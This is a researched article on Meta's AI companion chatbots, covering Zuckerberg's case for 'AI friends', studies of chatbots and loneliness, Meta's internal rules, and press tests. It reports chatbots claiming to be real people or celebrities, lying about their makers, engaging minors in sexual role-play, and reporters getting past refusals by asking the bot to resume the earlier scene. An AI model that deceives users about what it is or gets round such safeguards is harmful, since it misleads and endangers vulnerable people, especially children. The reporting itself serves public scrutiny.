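# Meta's AI friends and companions under Mark Zuckerberg

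## Meta's chatbots and Zuckerberg's case for AI friends

Meta Platforms owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Since September 2023 it has added chatbots, programs that converse in text or speech, to these apps, and has given many of the chatbots a name, a face and a personality. Some people use chatbots mainly for company, friendship or romance, and chatbots used this way are called AI companions. In the spring of 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder and chief executive, argued in a series of interviews that such programs could supply some of the connection people want but lack. His proposal became known by the phrase "AI friends", which means much the same as "AI companions".

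Zuckerberg takes people's choices as strong evidence that a product adds something to their lives. His critics mostly grant that people want more company and that talking to a chatbot can feel good, but they think people can choose and enjoy something that leaves them worse off. Some add that Meta, which makes most of its money from advertising, has reason to keep people using such a product.

### The assistant and the characters

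Meta has two kinds of chatbot, which it introduced on the same day. Meta AI is a general-purpose assistant that answers questions and makes images. AI characters each have a name, a picture and a personality. Meta's *Introducing New AI Experiences Across Our Family of Apps and Devices* (2023) presented the assistant and 28 characters, at first for users in the United States, and listed 14 characters that celebrities played under other names. Kendall Jenner appeared as Billie, a "ride-or-die companion" (a later variant, "Big sis Billie", no longer had her face). Tom Brady was Bru, a sports debater, and the YouTube star MrBeast was Zach, a teasing big brother. Meta wanted chatting with them to "feel like talking to familiar people".

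The characters used the celebrities' looks but nothing from their lives, which Meta compared to actors playing roles in a movie. Fortune (2023) doubted that younger users would notice the difference between the celebrities and the characters. Meta dropped the celebrity characters in the summer of 2024, less than a year after the launch, although it had reportedly paid one star as much as $5 million for six hours in a studio. Business Insider's *Meta scraps celebrity AI chatbots after less than a year* (2024) reported that the company said it had learned from them how people can use AI "to connect and create".

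The characters without a celebrity stayed up at that point, according to People of Color in Tech's *Meta Deletes AI Characters After Backlash Over Racist Profiles* (2025), although many accounts say all 28 vanished. The same article says few people noticed the remaining characters until the Financial Times wrote about Meta's plans on 27 December 2024. In comments reprinted by GZERO Media, Connor Hayes, a Meta vice president, had described a future in which AI characters have "bios and profile pictures" and post their own content. Users then found that some of these profiles already existed. One was Liv, a "proud Black queer momma of 2", which told a Washington Post columnist that none of its creators was Black. Another was Grandpa Brian, a retired textile businessman with an invented history. When asked why it had lied, the chatbot answered that it "took a shortcut with the truth", according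 to PetaPixel's *Meta Purges AI-Generated Facebook and Instagram Accounts Amid Backlash* (2025). Neither profile had posted since early 2024, and Meta removed both in January 2025.

Meta brought celebrities back in September 2024, when it gave its assistant, Meta AI, the ability to speak. CNN (2024) reported that users could choose among voices that John Cena, Judi Dench, Kristen Bell, Awkwafina and Keegan-Michael Key had worked with the company to train. Unlike Billie, these voices had no separate identity or backstory, and users were still talking to the assistant.

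By then Meta was also letting users create their own characters. It opened AI Studio in the United States in July 2024 (Meta, 2024), where anyone could give a chatbot a name, personality, tone and picture, then keep it private or publish it. Early examples included a dog that gives affirmations and a stress ball for bad days at work. Instagram creators could also build a likeness of themselves to answer fans' messages, with a label on its replies. A famous person could therefore appear in Meta's apps as the face of a fictional character, as a licensed voice, or as a chatbot they had set up to stand in for them.

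The assistant has been by far the bigger success, judging by Meta's own numbers. Meta (2024) reported more than 400 million monthly users for Meta AI in September 2024, and by April 2025 Zuckerberg was speaking of almost a billion, most of them in WhatsApp. These people used an assistant inside an app they already had, so the total doesn't measure how many want a character for a friend.

### The argument on the Dwarkesh Podcast

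Zuckerberg made his fullest case for AI friends in April 2025, in *Mark Zuckerberg*, an episode of Dwarkesh Patel's interview podcast. Patel said that people were going to have relationships with AI and asked how to make sure these would be healthy.

Zuckerberg began by declining to draw lines in advance. He said many of the questions can only be answered by seeing how people behave, and that declaring things bad too early "often cuts off value". His argument rests mainly on the premise that people are smart and know what is valuable in their lives. When a designer thinks something is bad and users think it is really valuable, he said, in his experience the users are usually right and the designer has not yet found the framework that explains why. He acknowledged that something bad occasionally happens in a product, and said good design should minimize it.

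He explained where the conviction came from in Stratechery's *An Interview with Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg About AI*, from around the same time. The interviewer reminded him that in 2017 he had wanted less video in Meta's apps so that people would feel good about using them. Zuckerberg counted that period among his mistakes because he had deferred too much to "so-called experts". He said that when an expert calls something bad and its users call it good, the users are probably right nine times out of ten.

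Part of this idea is what economists call revealed preference, the view that people's choices show what they value. Patel partly shares this outlook and called himself "pretty libertarian" about such things, but he doubted that someone on TikTok would claim to be happy with the hours they spent there. He had also tried a demonstration of Meta's augmented-reality glasses in which short videos scrolled past at the edge of his vision while he sat at a breakfast table, and he imagined an AI girlfriend on the other side. He feared that people would end up "reward-hacked". In machine learning, reward hacking happens when a program finds a way to collect its reward without doing the task. Applied to people, the term means that technology satisfies their impulses at the expense of their real interests.

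Zuckerberg answered that people have a good sense of what they want. He said the demonstration was only meant to show multitasking, that he did not think people would like things competing for their attention all day, and that good glasses should "get out of the way". This addresses the glasses but not TikTok, which people keep choosing even though, if Patel is right, they would not stand by the choice. Zuckerberg has a way to detect such cases, since earlier in the same conversation he listed what users report and say they want separately from their revealed preferences, among the things Meta looks at when judging its models. His premise is well supported when the two agree, but with companions they may not, and a premise that is usually right does not help identify the exceptions. He also made no exception for minors in these passages, although Meta's apps admit users from the age of 13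 and "people are smart" is a weaker reason to trust a 13-year-old's choice of companion than an adult's.

Zuckerberg next appealed to need, saying that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants meaningfully more, "something like 15". 404 Media's *Mark Zuckerberg Thinks You Don't Have Enough Friends* looked for a source and found nothing closer than a survey of men that a therapy company had commissioned. Even if the figures were right, it would take a further argument to show that a chatbot gives people some of the same good as a friend. Zuckerberg offered only part of one, the example that people already use Meta AI to rehearse a hard talk with a girlfriend or a boss. That example shows a chatbot being useful, but to people who want help with relationships they already have.

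Zuckerberg said the chatbots would "probably not" replace human company, and he added qualifications that headlines such as Axios' *In Meta's AI future, your friends are bots* (2025) left out. He told Patel that physical connections are better in many ways when people can have them. He told Stratechery that the ideal would be to connect people with the right people, and that AI would "probably be additive" to the friends someone has. He thought that everyone should probably have a therapist, and that people without a human one would have an AI. He also placed companionship among the bets for which "there's no existence proof yet".

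Justin McLeod, the chief executive of the dating app Hinge, did not believe Zuckerberg's claim that AI would probably not replace human contact. Lake (2025), in *Mark Zuckerberg’s dream for AI chatbots to become your friend*, quotes him comparing an AI friend to junk food, pleasant in the moment and draining over time. McLeod said Zuckerberg has a "reductive view" of friendship, as if a friend were someone who always says the right thing. He also said the chatbot will crowd out relationships that people should be building in the real world. Meta's spokesperson responded by pointing to Zuckerberg's original claim and his earlier remarks about difficult conversations.

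Help with a hard conversation is a different use from companionship, so defending it does little to defend AI companions, and the second remark repeats the prediction that McLeod was disputing. McLeod isn't neutral either, since Hinge makes its money by introducing people to each other. Still, Zuckerberg's own account gives some support to McLeod's second complaint. Right after telling Patel that people want about 15 friends, Zuckerberg added that at some point they are too busy for more. If time limits friendship, an hour with a chatbot can replace an hour with a friend, though it can also replace an hour of television, which would take no time away from friends. Experiments are needed to find out which happens, because a person's fondness for a chatbot doesn't show what it replaced.

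Zuckerberg also expected the stigma around AI companions to fade as society found the vocabulary to explain why the people who use them are "rational" and how doing so adds value to their lives. The stigma may well fade, but his argument assumes that companions benefit people without showing it, since habits can lose their stigma whether or not they do people good. His case is also hard to test if every objection counts as a sign that the objector lacks the right vocabulary.

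Finally, Zuckerberg expected the technology to become much more convincing. Meta was starting to personalize its assistant using people's profiles, contacts, earlier chats and what they looked at in their feeds. He thought the companions then on the market were weak in "embodiment", often showing just a still image of a therapist or girlfriend. He expected Codec Avatars, Meta's lifelike digital doubles, to make possible an always-on video chat with an AI that has gestures and expressions, which he considered important because he estimated that more than half of communication is nonverbal. He described virtual therapists and girlfriends as the business of "a handful of companies". This annoyed 404 Media, which had just reported that some of the many therapist characters on Meta's own AI Studio claimed licences they did not have.

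This last point is an odd reassurance, because a companion that knows its user well and has a face that reacts will be better company but also harder to stop using, which was Patel's original worry. Personalization also reduces privacy. Axios noted at the time that Meta could train its models on people's conversations, and that Americans had no general way to opt out.

### The incentive to keep people talking

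Alison Lee, a former Meta researcher then at the Rithm Project, a nonprofit concerned with young people's social ties, told Reuters in August 2025 that the best way to sustain use over time is to prey on people's desire to be seen and affirmed. She connected this with social media companies' practice of encouraging more use to sell more advertising.

Zuckerberg's description of Meta's prospects fits her account fairly well. He told Stratechery that he saw four ways for AI to make money: better advertising, more engagement with the feeds, chatbots that sell for businesses, and new products such as Meta AI, which would eventually recommend purchases and charge for subscriptions. He also thought Meta understood people's "not wanting to feel alone" better than companies that make productivity tools.

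Meta's incentive to keep people coming back weakens Zuckerberg's main piece of evidence, because he treats use as a sign of value. If a company designs a character to keep people talking, long conversations partly measure how well the design works. Meta would need some other sign of value, such as how people feel about the habit months later. The incentive doesn't prove that AI companions are bad for anyone, since restaurants also profit from return visits without their food necessarily being harmful.

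### Developers who want machines to seem like machines

Most of Meta's rivals have focused on assistants for work, more as a choice of market than from an objection to AI friends. Mustafa Suleyman, the chief executive of Microsoft AI, did object on principle in an August 2025 essay, *We must build AI for people; not to be a person*. He argued that developers should not build "seemingly conscious AI", meaning systems that show the outward signs of consciousness so convincingly that people believe they are conscious, whether or not they are. He also argued that an AI should always present itself as an AI and should not claim feelings or experiences. Suleyman does not object to a warm or supportive chatbot, and he and Zuckerberg could probably agree on the user rehearsing a talk with the boss. They disagree about design choices that make a chatbot seem to be a person. Zuckerberg sees a companion's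 crude animated face as a defect that better avatars will fix, while Suleyman sees it as safer. Suleyman also wants developers to set the limit before they build, and Zuckerberg says that prescribing such things in advance cuts off value.

### From friends to agents

After April 2025 Zuckerberg talked less and less about companions. In May, at a conference held by the payments company Stripe, he still said that people would want a system that understands them "in the way that their feed algorithms do". His July letter was about "personal superintelligence", AI beyond human ability that works for one individual. Fortune (2025) quoted his hope that such a system would help its owner "be a better friend". He had already told Stratechery in the spring that an AI could remind him of things about the people he cares about and help him make plans with them, but by July he was emphasizing this help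 with human friendships over AI companionship.

The 2026 statements go further in the same direction. In a video released on 23 July, Meta rejected the idea that AI "will make us less connected". The video was part of a campaign described in Axios' *Mark Zuckerberg launches AI optimism campaign* (2026). A week later, Zuckerberg predicted that within five years billions of people would have a personal AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says billions will have a personal AI agent*). On 10 August, Meta published a long essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which describes an agent that works around the clock to improve its owner's relationships, health, career and finances. The agent watches Zuckerberg exercise and plans recipes for him to bake with his daughter. The essay does not mention AI friends, companions or therapists.

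On the same day, Meta stopped letting people create or edit characters in AI Studio because it wants to concentrate on products that run on its newer model, Muse Spark. Existing characters and chats stay active, and Meta is moving them to newer models. In September it launched Muse, a free agent that answers questions and helps with purchases, according to *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (Hutchinson, 2026).

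Zuckerberg's emphasis shifted considerably, from an AI that keeps people company to one that runs errands for them. He has not withdrawn the earlier argument, and the new one faces the same objection. Sherry Turkle, who founded the Initiative on Technology and Self at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, read the baking story as a machine entering "the most intimate moments with his family". She told Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, that most parents are trying to find more time with their children. Zuckerberg would presumably answer that the agent orders the ingredients but he still does the baking.

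The premise about choice was a rule for designing products in 2025, and the 2026 essay extends it to all of AI. According to the essay, there is no single answer to what makes the best life, so people should decide what matters in their own, and a well-made agent shares its owner's goals rather than the company's. But Patel's TikTok user has at least two goals, wanting another video at midnight and wishing in the morning to have slept, and the essay does not explain which the agent should serve.

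## What surveys and experiments show about AI friends and loneliness

Zuckerberg said that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants 15. US polls suggest that the first figure is a little low, even if he meant close friends, and that the second is far too high. Since 2023, researchers have also run several experiments to test whether chatbots relieve loneliness.

### How many friends Americans have and want

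Pew Research Center (2023) asked 5,057 adults how many close friends they had, not counting family. Eight percent had none, 7% had one, 14% had two and 18% had three, a total of 47%. Another 13% had four, so the median American has four close friends. Only 29% have fewer than three. Zuckerberg may have been thinking of the mean, but that would be about 4.2 even if everyone who answered "10 or more" had exactly ten.

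Other polls give somewhat lower numbers. *The State of American Friendship* (Cox, 2021) found that 49% of 2,019 adults had three or fewer close friends, up from 27% in 1990. In YouGov's *Friendship and Loneliness* (2026), a poll of 1,066 adult citizens, the median was three close friends and 47% had fewer. The YouGov result is the closest to Zuckerberg's figure, but YouGov polls people who sign up to take surveys, while Pew Research Center recruits its panel by sampling home addresses at random.

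Zuckerberg said "people they would consider friends", a looser category than close friends that gives a higher count. *The American Friendship Project* (Pennington, Hall and colleagues, 2024) asked 2,243 adults in 2023 how many friends they had in total. About 49% had five or fewer, so the median falls just inside the six-to-ten bracket. The count also depends heavily on how researchers ask. When the same project had people list their friends, 34% listed five or more in 2022 and 74% did in 2023, after researchers redesigned the questionnaire.

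The number 15 may come from research associated with Robin Dunbar, a British psychologist known for estimating that people maintain about 150 relationships. *Evolution of social relationships between first-year students at middle school* describes these relationships as nested circles of about 1.5, 5, 15, 50 and 150 people. Zuckerberg didn't mention Dunbar, so the match is only suggestive. The research also wouldn't support his claim, because the circles describe how many relationships people have and he was talking about how many they want.

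YouGov asked people how many close friends they would have in an ideal world. The median answer was four, and 11% said 11 or more. For the mean to reach Zuckerberg's figure of 15, that 11% would have to want about 100 close friends each.

Many people want more from friendship, but not necessarily more friends. Pennington and colleagues found that among people with at least one friend, 76% were satisfied with how many they had, while 47% were not as close to their friends as they would like. An extra friend, human or artificial, wouldn't obviously bring them closer to the friends they already have.

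Zuckerberg's claim that many people feel alone has better support. In YouGov's poll, 21% of respondents said they always or often felt lonely, including a third of adults under 30. Pew Research Center (2025) found that about one in six Americans feel lonely or isolated, and that men do not feel lonely more often than women.

### Relief after a conversation

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues, 2024) provides the best evidence that AI companions help. The researchers built their own companion on OpenAI's language models and measured loneliness with three questions scored on a 100-point scale.

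In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes chatting with the companion, chatting with a stranger, using YouTube or doing nothing. Average loneliness fell from 33.5 to 26.8 among the 54 people who talked to what they knew was a chatbot, and from 38.4 to 31.3 among the 46 who talked to a stranger. It rose among those who did nothing. Both drops were about a quarter of a standard deviation, where by convention 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one. The groups were small, and the researchers excluded about half of their recruits, mostly for failing a comprehension check, although the results held when they included those people. The experiment also shows only that the chatbot did about as well as a stranger on the internet, which is a much lower standard than a friend.

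In a larger experiment with 1,381 people, researchers gave the same model three sets of instructions, producing a caring companion called Jessie, a formal assistant, and a program that could only help with grammar, arithmetic and unit conversion. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points after a chat with Jessie, by 2.1 after a chat with the assistant, and not at all after using the third program. The gap between Jessie and the third program was half a standard deviation. People also rated Jessie 71 out of 100 for making them feel heard, compared with 25 for the assistant. Since the model was the same, the relief seems to come largely from the companion's manner.

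People who answer questions about loneliness before and after talking to a caring chatbot may guess what the researchers hope to find. De Freitas and colleagues therefore ran another experiment, with 713 people, that asked about loneliness only after the chat. The average loneliness score was 25.6 for Jessie's users and 36.9 for users of the limited program. People could still have guessed the purpose, but with this design their guesses are less likely to explain the whole effect. There is good evidence that an AI friend eases loneliness just after a conversation.

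### Change over weeks

The evidence for lasting relief is much weaker. De Freitas and colleagues also had people talk to their companion for 15 minutes a day for a week, while a comparison group only answered the loneliness questions. The 314 chatbot users who finished were on average 5.9 points less lonely after their daily chats than before them. But loneliness declined from day to day at least as quickly in the comparison group, so there is no sign that the relief from each chat built up over the week.

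In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a popular companion app, or playing word games. They found no significant overall difference between the groups in loneliness, measured on a 20-question scale, or in social health. This is a better test of lasting benefit than a survey taken straight after a chat, although a trial of this size could miss a small effect. Companions may also help some people and hurt others. People who wanted company more tended to see Replika as more humanlike, and those who saw it that way reported larger effects on their relationships with family and friends. These effects could be good or bad, because the researchers' measure counted only their size.

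In the largest of these trials, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned people to type or use one of two voice modes, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. Loneliness fell slightly over the month, and so did the time people spent socializing. Because every participant used ChatGPT, the researchers could not tell whether it caused either change. They mention holidays and the season as possible causes.

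The random assignments are more informative. The researchers designed the personal conversations to resemble talking to a companion, with prompts such as a request for help reflecting on what one is grateful for. People assigned to these conversations ended the month slightly lonelier than those who chose their own topics, but also slightly less emotionally dependent on the chatbot. Those who used the voice modes ended slightly less lonely and less dependent than those who used text, but this advantage faded with heavier use. All of these differences were small. Because 71.5% of the participants had never used a companion chatbot before, the trial also provides little evidence about people who seek one out.

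*AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a study in which texting a randomly chosen peer every day reduced loneliness more than texting an AI companion. The comparison somewhat favored the peers, because they had met briefly in person beforehand and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because De Freitas and colleagues mostly measured how people felt minutes after a chat, while the longer trials measured how they felt in general. A chatbot could cheer someone up every evening and still leave them just as lonely at the end of the month. None of these trials has shown that a companion caused a lasting reduction in loneliness.

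### People who already use companions

Experiments on newcomers may miss what happens after months of attachment. So *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to fictional and user-made characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. By then, 108 had stopped using the app. Those who used it intensively at the time of the first survey were more likely to still be using it, and they later used chatbots more for companionship and confided in them more.

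People with stronger social engagement with chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person, and people who spent less time with others had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as a sign that companions displace human company. Other explanations also fit the data, because the researchers measured chatbot use, time with other people and well-being in that same survey. Engagement at the start had no significant direct link to well-being a year later, and the indirect links were very weak. The study also lost nearly two thirds of its original participants.

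A link between heavy use and loneliness can arise in at least three ways. Time with a chatbot may make someone lonelier by replacing time with people. Someone who is already lonely may turn to a chatbot because nobody else is around. A breakup or a move to a new city may cause both the loneliness and the heavy use. In the last two cases, the chatbot could be helping its heaviest users even though they are lonelier than other people.

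The same problem affects the best-known result of the ChatGPT trial. Fang and colleagues found that people who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, socialized less and depended on it more. But the researchers set only a daily minimum and did not assign people to heavy or light use. They adjusted for how lonely people were at the start, which helps, but someone who became lonelier during the month might have chatted more as a result. Use was also light, averaging just over five minutes a day, and even the heaviest user averaged less than half an hour.

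### Whether chatbots displace human company

One way to avoid this problem is to take chatbots away from people who already use them. For *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or a single day, assigned at random. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services.

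Those who abstained for two weeks became a tenth of a standard deviation less lonely than the comparison group, and they reported seeing people in person more often. The gap in loneliness remained two weeks after the experiment ended. The abstainers' working hours, mood and general well-being hadn't changed measurably.

The effect is small, and the participants knew they were giving up AI. Someone paid to go without it for two weeks may also make a point of calling friends. In the comparison group, 74% finished the study, against 86% of the long abstainers, although the estimates were similar after the researchers adjusted for this. Longtime ChatGPT users benefited more from the break but heavy daily users did not, which is odd because the heavy users had the most time to regain.

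Most participants used ChatGPT for practical tasks, and only about 3% of the collected conversations were about relationships or personal reflection. The experiment therefore doesn't show what happens when someone gives up an AI friend. It is more relevant to Meta AI and to the personal agents that Zuckerberg has promoted since 2025. Some participants said that without AI they had asked colleagues for ideas or relatives for recipes, and Zuckerberg uses his own agent to plan recipes. A program can apparently replace some human contact without offering company. However, 42% of the comments from the long abstainers described little or no change in their social lives.

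Little evidence so far supports Zuckerberg's prediction that AI would "probably not" replace human connections. The one randomized test of taking chatbots away is evidence against it, and the survey of Character.AI users is weaker evidence against it. The best evidence for it is Guingrich and Graziano's finding that Replika caused no significant overall harm to people's relationships, but participants used it for only ten minutes a day for three weeks, which left them plenty of time for friends. It is plausible but unproven that companions in particular displace human relationships. An experiment like Zhao and colleagues', with committed users of companion apps, would be a much better test.

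### Teenagers and Meta's own characters

Common Sense Media, a US nonprofit that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers in 2025 and found that 72% had used an AI companion at least once. More than half used one at least a few times a month, according to Zhang and colleagues, who cite the survey. A much smaller share, 12%, used companions for emotional or mental health support, according to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*. The 72% therefore includes many teenagers who were not looking for that kind of help, and it doesn't measure how many have an AI friend. Still, 12% of teenagers is a lot of people, and the experiments described here recruited adults, so they can't show whether a companion helps or harms a 14-year-old.

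None of these studies tested Meta's AI characters either. The researchers used ChatGPT, Replika, Character.AI or a chatbot of their own. De Freitas and colleagues, whose results are the most favorable, instructed their chatbot, Jessie, to be caring and friendly, and they caution that apps optimized for other purposes might not reduce loneliness in the same way. Their findings apply to Meta's characters only to the extent that those characters behave like Jessie.

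## What Meta's internal rules allowed and how its chatbots behaved

Meta gave the people who trained its chatbots more than 200 pages of rules, parts of which had little in common with the instructions De Freitas and colleagues wrote for Jessie. The rules and a set of internal emails show what Meta permitted and who objected, and journalists' tests show what the chatbots could be prompted to do. This evidence doesn't show how often ordinary users had such conversations, which only Meta can count.

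### The Content Risk Standards

Reuters made the rules public on 14 August 2025 in *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved the document, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Employees and contractors used it to decide whether a chatbot's reply to a given prompt was acceptable. Meta noted in the document that an acceptable reply was not necessarily "ideal or even preferable", so the standards set a minimum. Jeff Horwitz, the reporter who obtained the document, told Hendrix (2025) in *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots* that Meta would not adjust the model to prevent a reply that was acceptable under the standards.

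The standards permitted chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". The sample replies that Meta marked as acceptable included physical intimacy in role-play with a minor and admiration of an eight-year-old's body. The standards did prohibit chatbots from describing a child under 13 as sexually desirable, but Meta's apps do not admit children under 13. Reuters reported no matching limit for users aged 13 to 17.

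The standards also allowed chatbots to give false information. Chatbots were not supposed to give definitive medical advice with words such as "I recommend", but one reply that the standards allowed described healing crystals as the usual treatment for advanced colon cancer. Meta explained that it had "no policy requirement for information to be accurate". It relied on a disclaimer at the start of each chat.

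Horwitz found no restriction in the document on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users in person, though the standards were detailed elsewhere. For example, they suggested answering a request for a topless picture of Taylor Swift with a picture of her holding an enormous fish.

Meta confirmed the document was authentic. Its spokesman Andy Stone said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies", and that Meta had removed them after Reuters asked about them. He said Meta's policies prohibited sexualized role-play between adults and minors, but acknowledged that enforcement had been inconsistent. According to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*, a representative had also described the offending passages as hypotheticals rather than policy.

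Neither explanation fits the document well. The standards used hypothetical examples to show trainers what to accept, so calling a passage hypothetical does not make it harmless. An oversight is more plausible, since people who approve 200 pages may not study every example. But the permission was a general rule, illustrated with examples, and several departments reviewed it without removing it.

Meta kept the rules that let its chatbots engage in romantic role-play with adults and give false information. It declined to give Reuters the updated document, so outsiders could not check what had replaced the deleted passages.

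We can learn more about Meta from these rules than from its rules for users' posts. Evelyn Douek, who studies the regulation of online speech at Stanford Law School, told Reuters that allowing a user to post troubling material differs from producing it. A company that allows such a post can appeal to the user's freedom of speech, but here Meta was deciding what its own product could write to a child.

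### What Zuckerberg told his staff

The standards do not show how much of this Zuckerberg wanted, but a child safety lawsuit against Meta provides better evidence. Raúl Torrez, the attorney general of New Mexico, filed the suit in 2023 and persuaded the court in November 2025 to include chatbot records. Meta had argued that producing them so close to trial was "entirely infeasible", according to Axios' *AI chatbots loom over tech and social media lawsuits* (2025). In January 2026 a court filing made some of Meta's internal emails and messages public.

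In the messages, senior safety staff objected around the time the companions were released in early 2024. Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026) quotes Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, who wrote that January that he did not find it "advisable or defensible" to market a product that creates underage romantic characters for adults. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, agreed that staff should push to block such characters. Nick Clegg, then the head of global policy, worried that sexual interaction could become teenagers' main use of Meta's companions. He asked whether Meta wanted the products to be known for that, and predicted a backlash.

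According to a summary of a meeting on 20 February 2024, Zuckerberg wanted to present the policy in terms of "choice and non-censorship", make it "less restrictive than proposed" and let adults have racier conversations about sex. In March an employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls that could switch the chatbots off, but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, calling it a "Mark decision". The same exchange mentions work on romance chatbots that would be open to users under 18.

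This evidence has clear weaknesses. Zuckerberg wrote none of the messages cited in the filing. His colleagues were reporting his views, and the remark about parental controls is third-hand, since an employee was repeating what managers said he had decided. The state also chose which documents to cite, and Stone accused it of "cherry-picking". One message, from February 2024, supports Meta. In it, an employee relayed that Zuckerberg wanted to block explicit chats for at least the younger teens and to stop adults from using underage characters for romance.

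The accounts are compatible, though. A ban on explicit chats with younger teens still permits romantic chats that aren't explicit, and it may not cover older teens at all. Much of what the Content Risk Standards allowed falls outside such a ban. The meeting summary also resembles the case against early limits that Zuckerberg made to Patel a year later, except that inside Meta he apparently made a narrow exception for minors.

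The Wall Street Journal's *Meta’s ‘Digital Companions’ Will Talk Sex With Users* (2025) had already reported a similar account from employees. At a hacking conference in 2023, contestants found that Meta's chatbot was much harder to provoke into misbehaving than its rivals, but also duller. Product managers then told staff that Zuckerberg was upset with them for being too cautious. Meta later exempted romantic role-play from its ban on explicit content.

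According to the employees, Zuckerberg wanted to know in the fall of 2024 why the chatbots could not use people's profile data in conversation or message them first, as a friend would. He said he had missed out on Snapchat and TikTok and "won't miss on this". He initially vetoed a proposal to restrict companions to older teens. Late that year, after more senior executives joined the lobbying, he agreed to bar registered teen accounts from user-made characters. Meta denied that he had resisted adding safeguards.

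Two people also told Reuters that Zuckerberg had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. That isn't fully independent confirmation, because Horwitz worked on the story at The Wall Street Journal before he moved to Reuters and may have relied on the same people. The court documents are a separate source and support the same account. Zuckerberg probably pushed for looser rules, but nothing published so far shows that he knew about the passages on children in the standards.

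### Test conversations

Over several months beginning in January 2025, Wall Street Journal reporters held hundreds of test conversations with Meta's chatbots, posing as users of various ages. Both Meta AI and user-made characters engaged in sexual role-play and sometimes escalated it, including when the user or the character was a minor. Meta AI did so even with accounts registered to 13-year-olds. The decision to keep teenagers away from user-made characters hadn't covered Meta AI, which was in the search bar of apps they already used. The chatbots behaved the same way in voices Meta had licensed from celebrities, although people familiar with the deals said the company had promised the actors it would prevent this.

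The safeguards sometimes worked. Meta AI often refused or steered a young user toward something innocent, like building a snowman. But the reporters could regularly get around this by asking it to return to the earlier scene.

Meta called the tests manipulative and unrepresentative of how most people use companions. A spokesman called the scenario "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical", and referred to people who spend hours manipulating the products.

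Meta is right that the tests cannot show how common such conversations were, because the reporters were looking for failures and published no failure rate. But asking a chatbot to go back to the previous scene takes no special skill, and a curious 14-year-old might well try it. A Meta employee had also written that the AI would break its rules "within a few prompts" even if the user claimed to be 13. In August 2026, the judge in the New Mexico case wrote in the First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) that harmful use of the chatbots by adolescents and others was "not only foreseeable but reasonably expected".

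Despite its objections, Meta changed its products after seeing the findings. It created a version of Meta AI for accounts registered to teens that would not go beyond kissing, and it sharply limited explicit talk in the celebrity voices. Some characters that had presented themselves as minors began to call themselves "ageless", though not consistently. In later tests, Meta AI still often allowed sexual role-play with users who merely said they were underage, so the protection depended largely on the age listed on the account. Meta removed the permission for romantic conversations with children from the Content Risk Standards only in August, about four months after the article appeared.

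Horwitz's later tests, in the summer of 2025, are harder to dismiss as manipulation because he posed as an ordinary adult and made small talk. Meta's characters asked about his love life and routinely proposed themselves as partners unless he firmly turned them down. They often suggested meeting in person without prompting and assured him that they were real people. Meta openly permitted romantic role-play for adults. These tests are better evidence of how the characters usually behaved than a search for the worst output would be.

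### Celebrities who had not agreed

Later in August 2025, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* described dozens of flirtatious chatbots that used the names and faces of stars, including Swift, Scarlett Johansson, Anne Hathaway and Selena Gomez. Over several weeks of testing, the chatbots often insisted they were the real stars, routinely made sexual advances and often invited the test user to meet. When asked for intimate pictures, chatbots of adult stars produced photorealistic ones. Users had also created publicly available chatbots of child actors.

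Users made many of these characters, but a product leader in Meta's generative AI division made at least three, including two of Swift. Stone said the employee had created her chatbots for product testing. Users had interacted with her characters more than 10 million times, according to figures the chatbots displayed. That total includes her non-celebrity characters, and it counts interactions rather than people or romantic conversations. Still, that is a great deal of use for a test, and it suggests that flirtatious characters were not a fringe interest.

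Meta prohibited "direct impersonation" but accepted celebrity characters labeled as parody, and some of these characters had no such label. A label probably wouldn't have solved the problem anyway, since a chatbot that insists it is Taylor Swift contradicts the label. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, questioned whether the characters qualified for the legal protection given to imitations, because they just used the stars' images. Meta deleted about a dozen of the characters shortly before the article appeared.

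Stone said Meta's tools should not have produced intimate images of the adults or any pictures of the child actors, and he attributed the lingerie pictures to failures of enforcement. The Content Risk Standards partly support him, since they required staff to reject requests for nude images of Swift. In this case the chatbots behaved worse than the rules allowed, so the standards alone do not establish what the chatbots did in other cases, whether the rules were strict or lax.

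### The death of Thongbue Wongbandue

*Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York* (Horwitz, 2025) tells the story of Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old retired chef in New Jersey whose friends called him Bue. A stroke had ended his career in 2017, and by early 2025 he was having bouts of confusion and had recently got lost in his own neighborhood. His wife, Linda, had booked a dementia screening, but the earliest available appointment was three months away.

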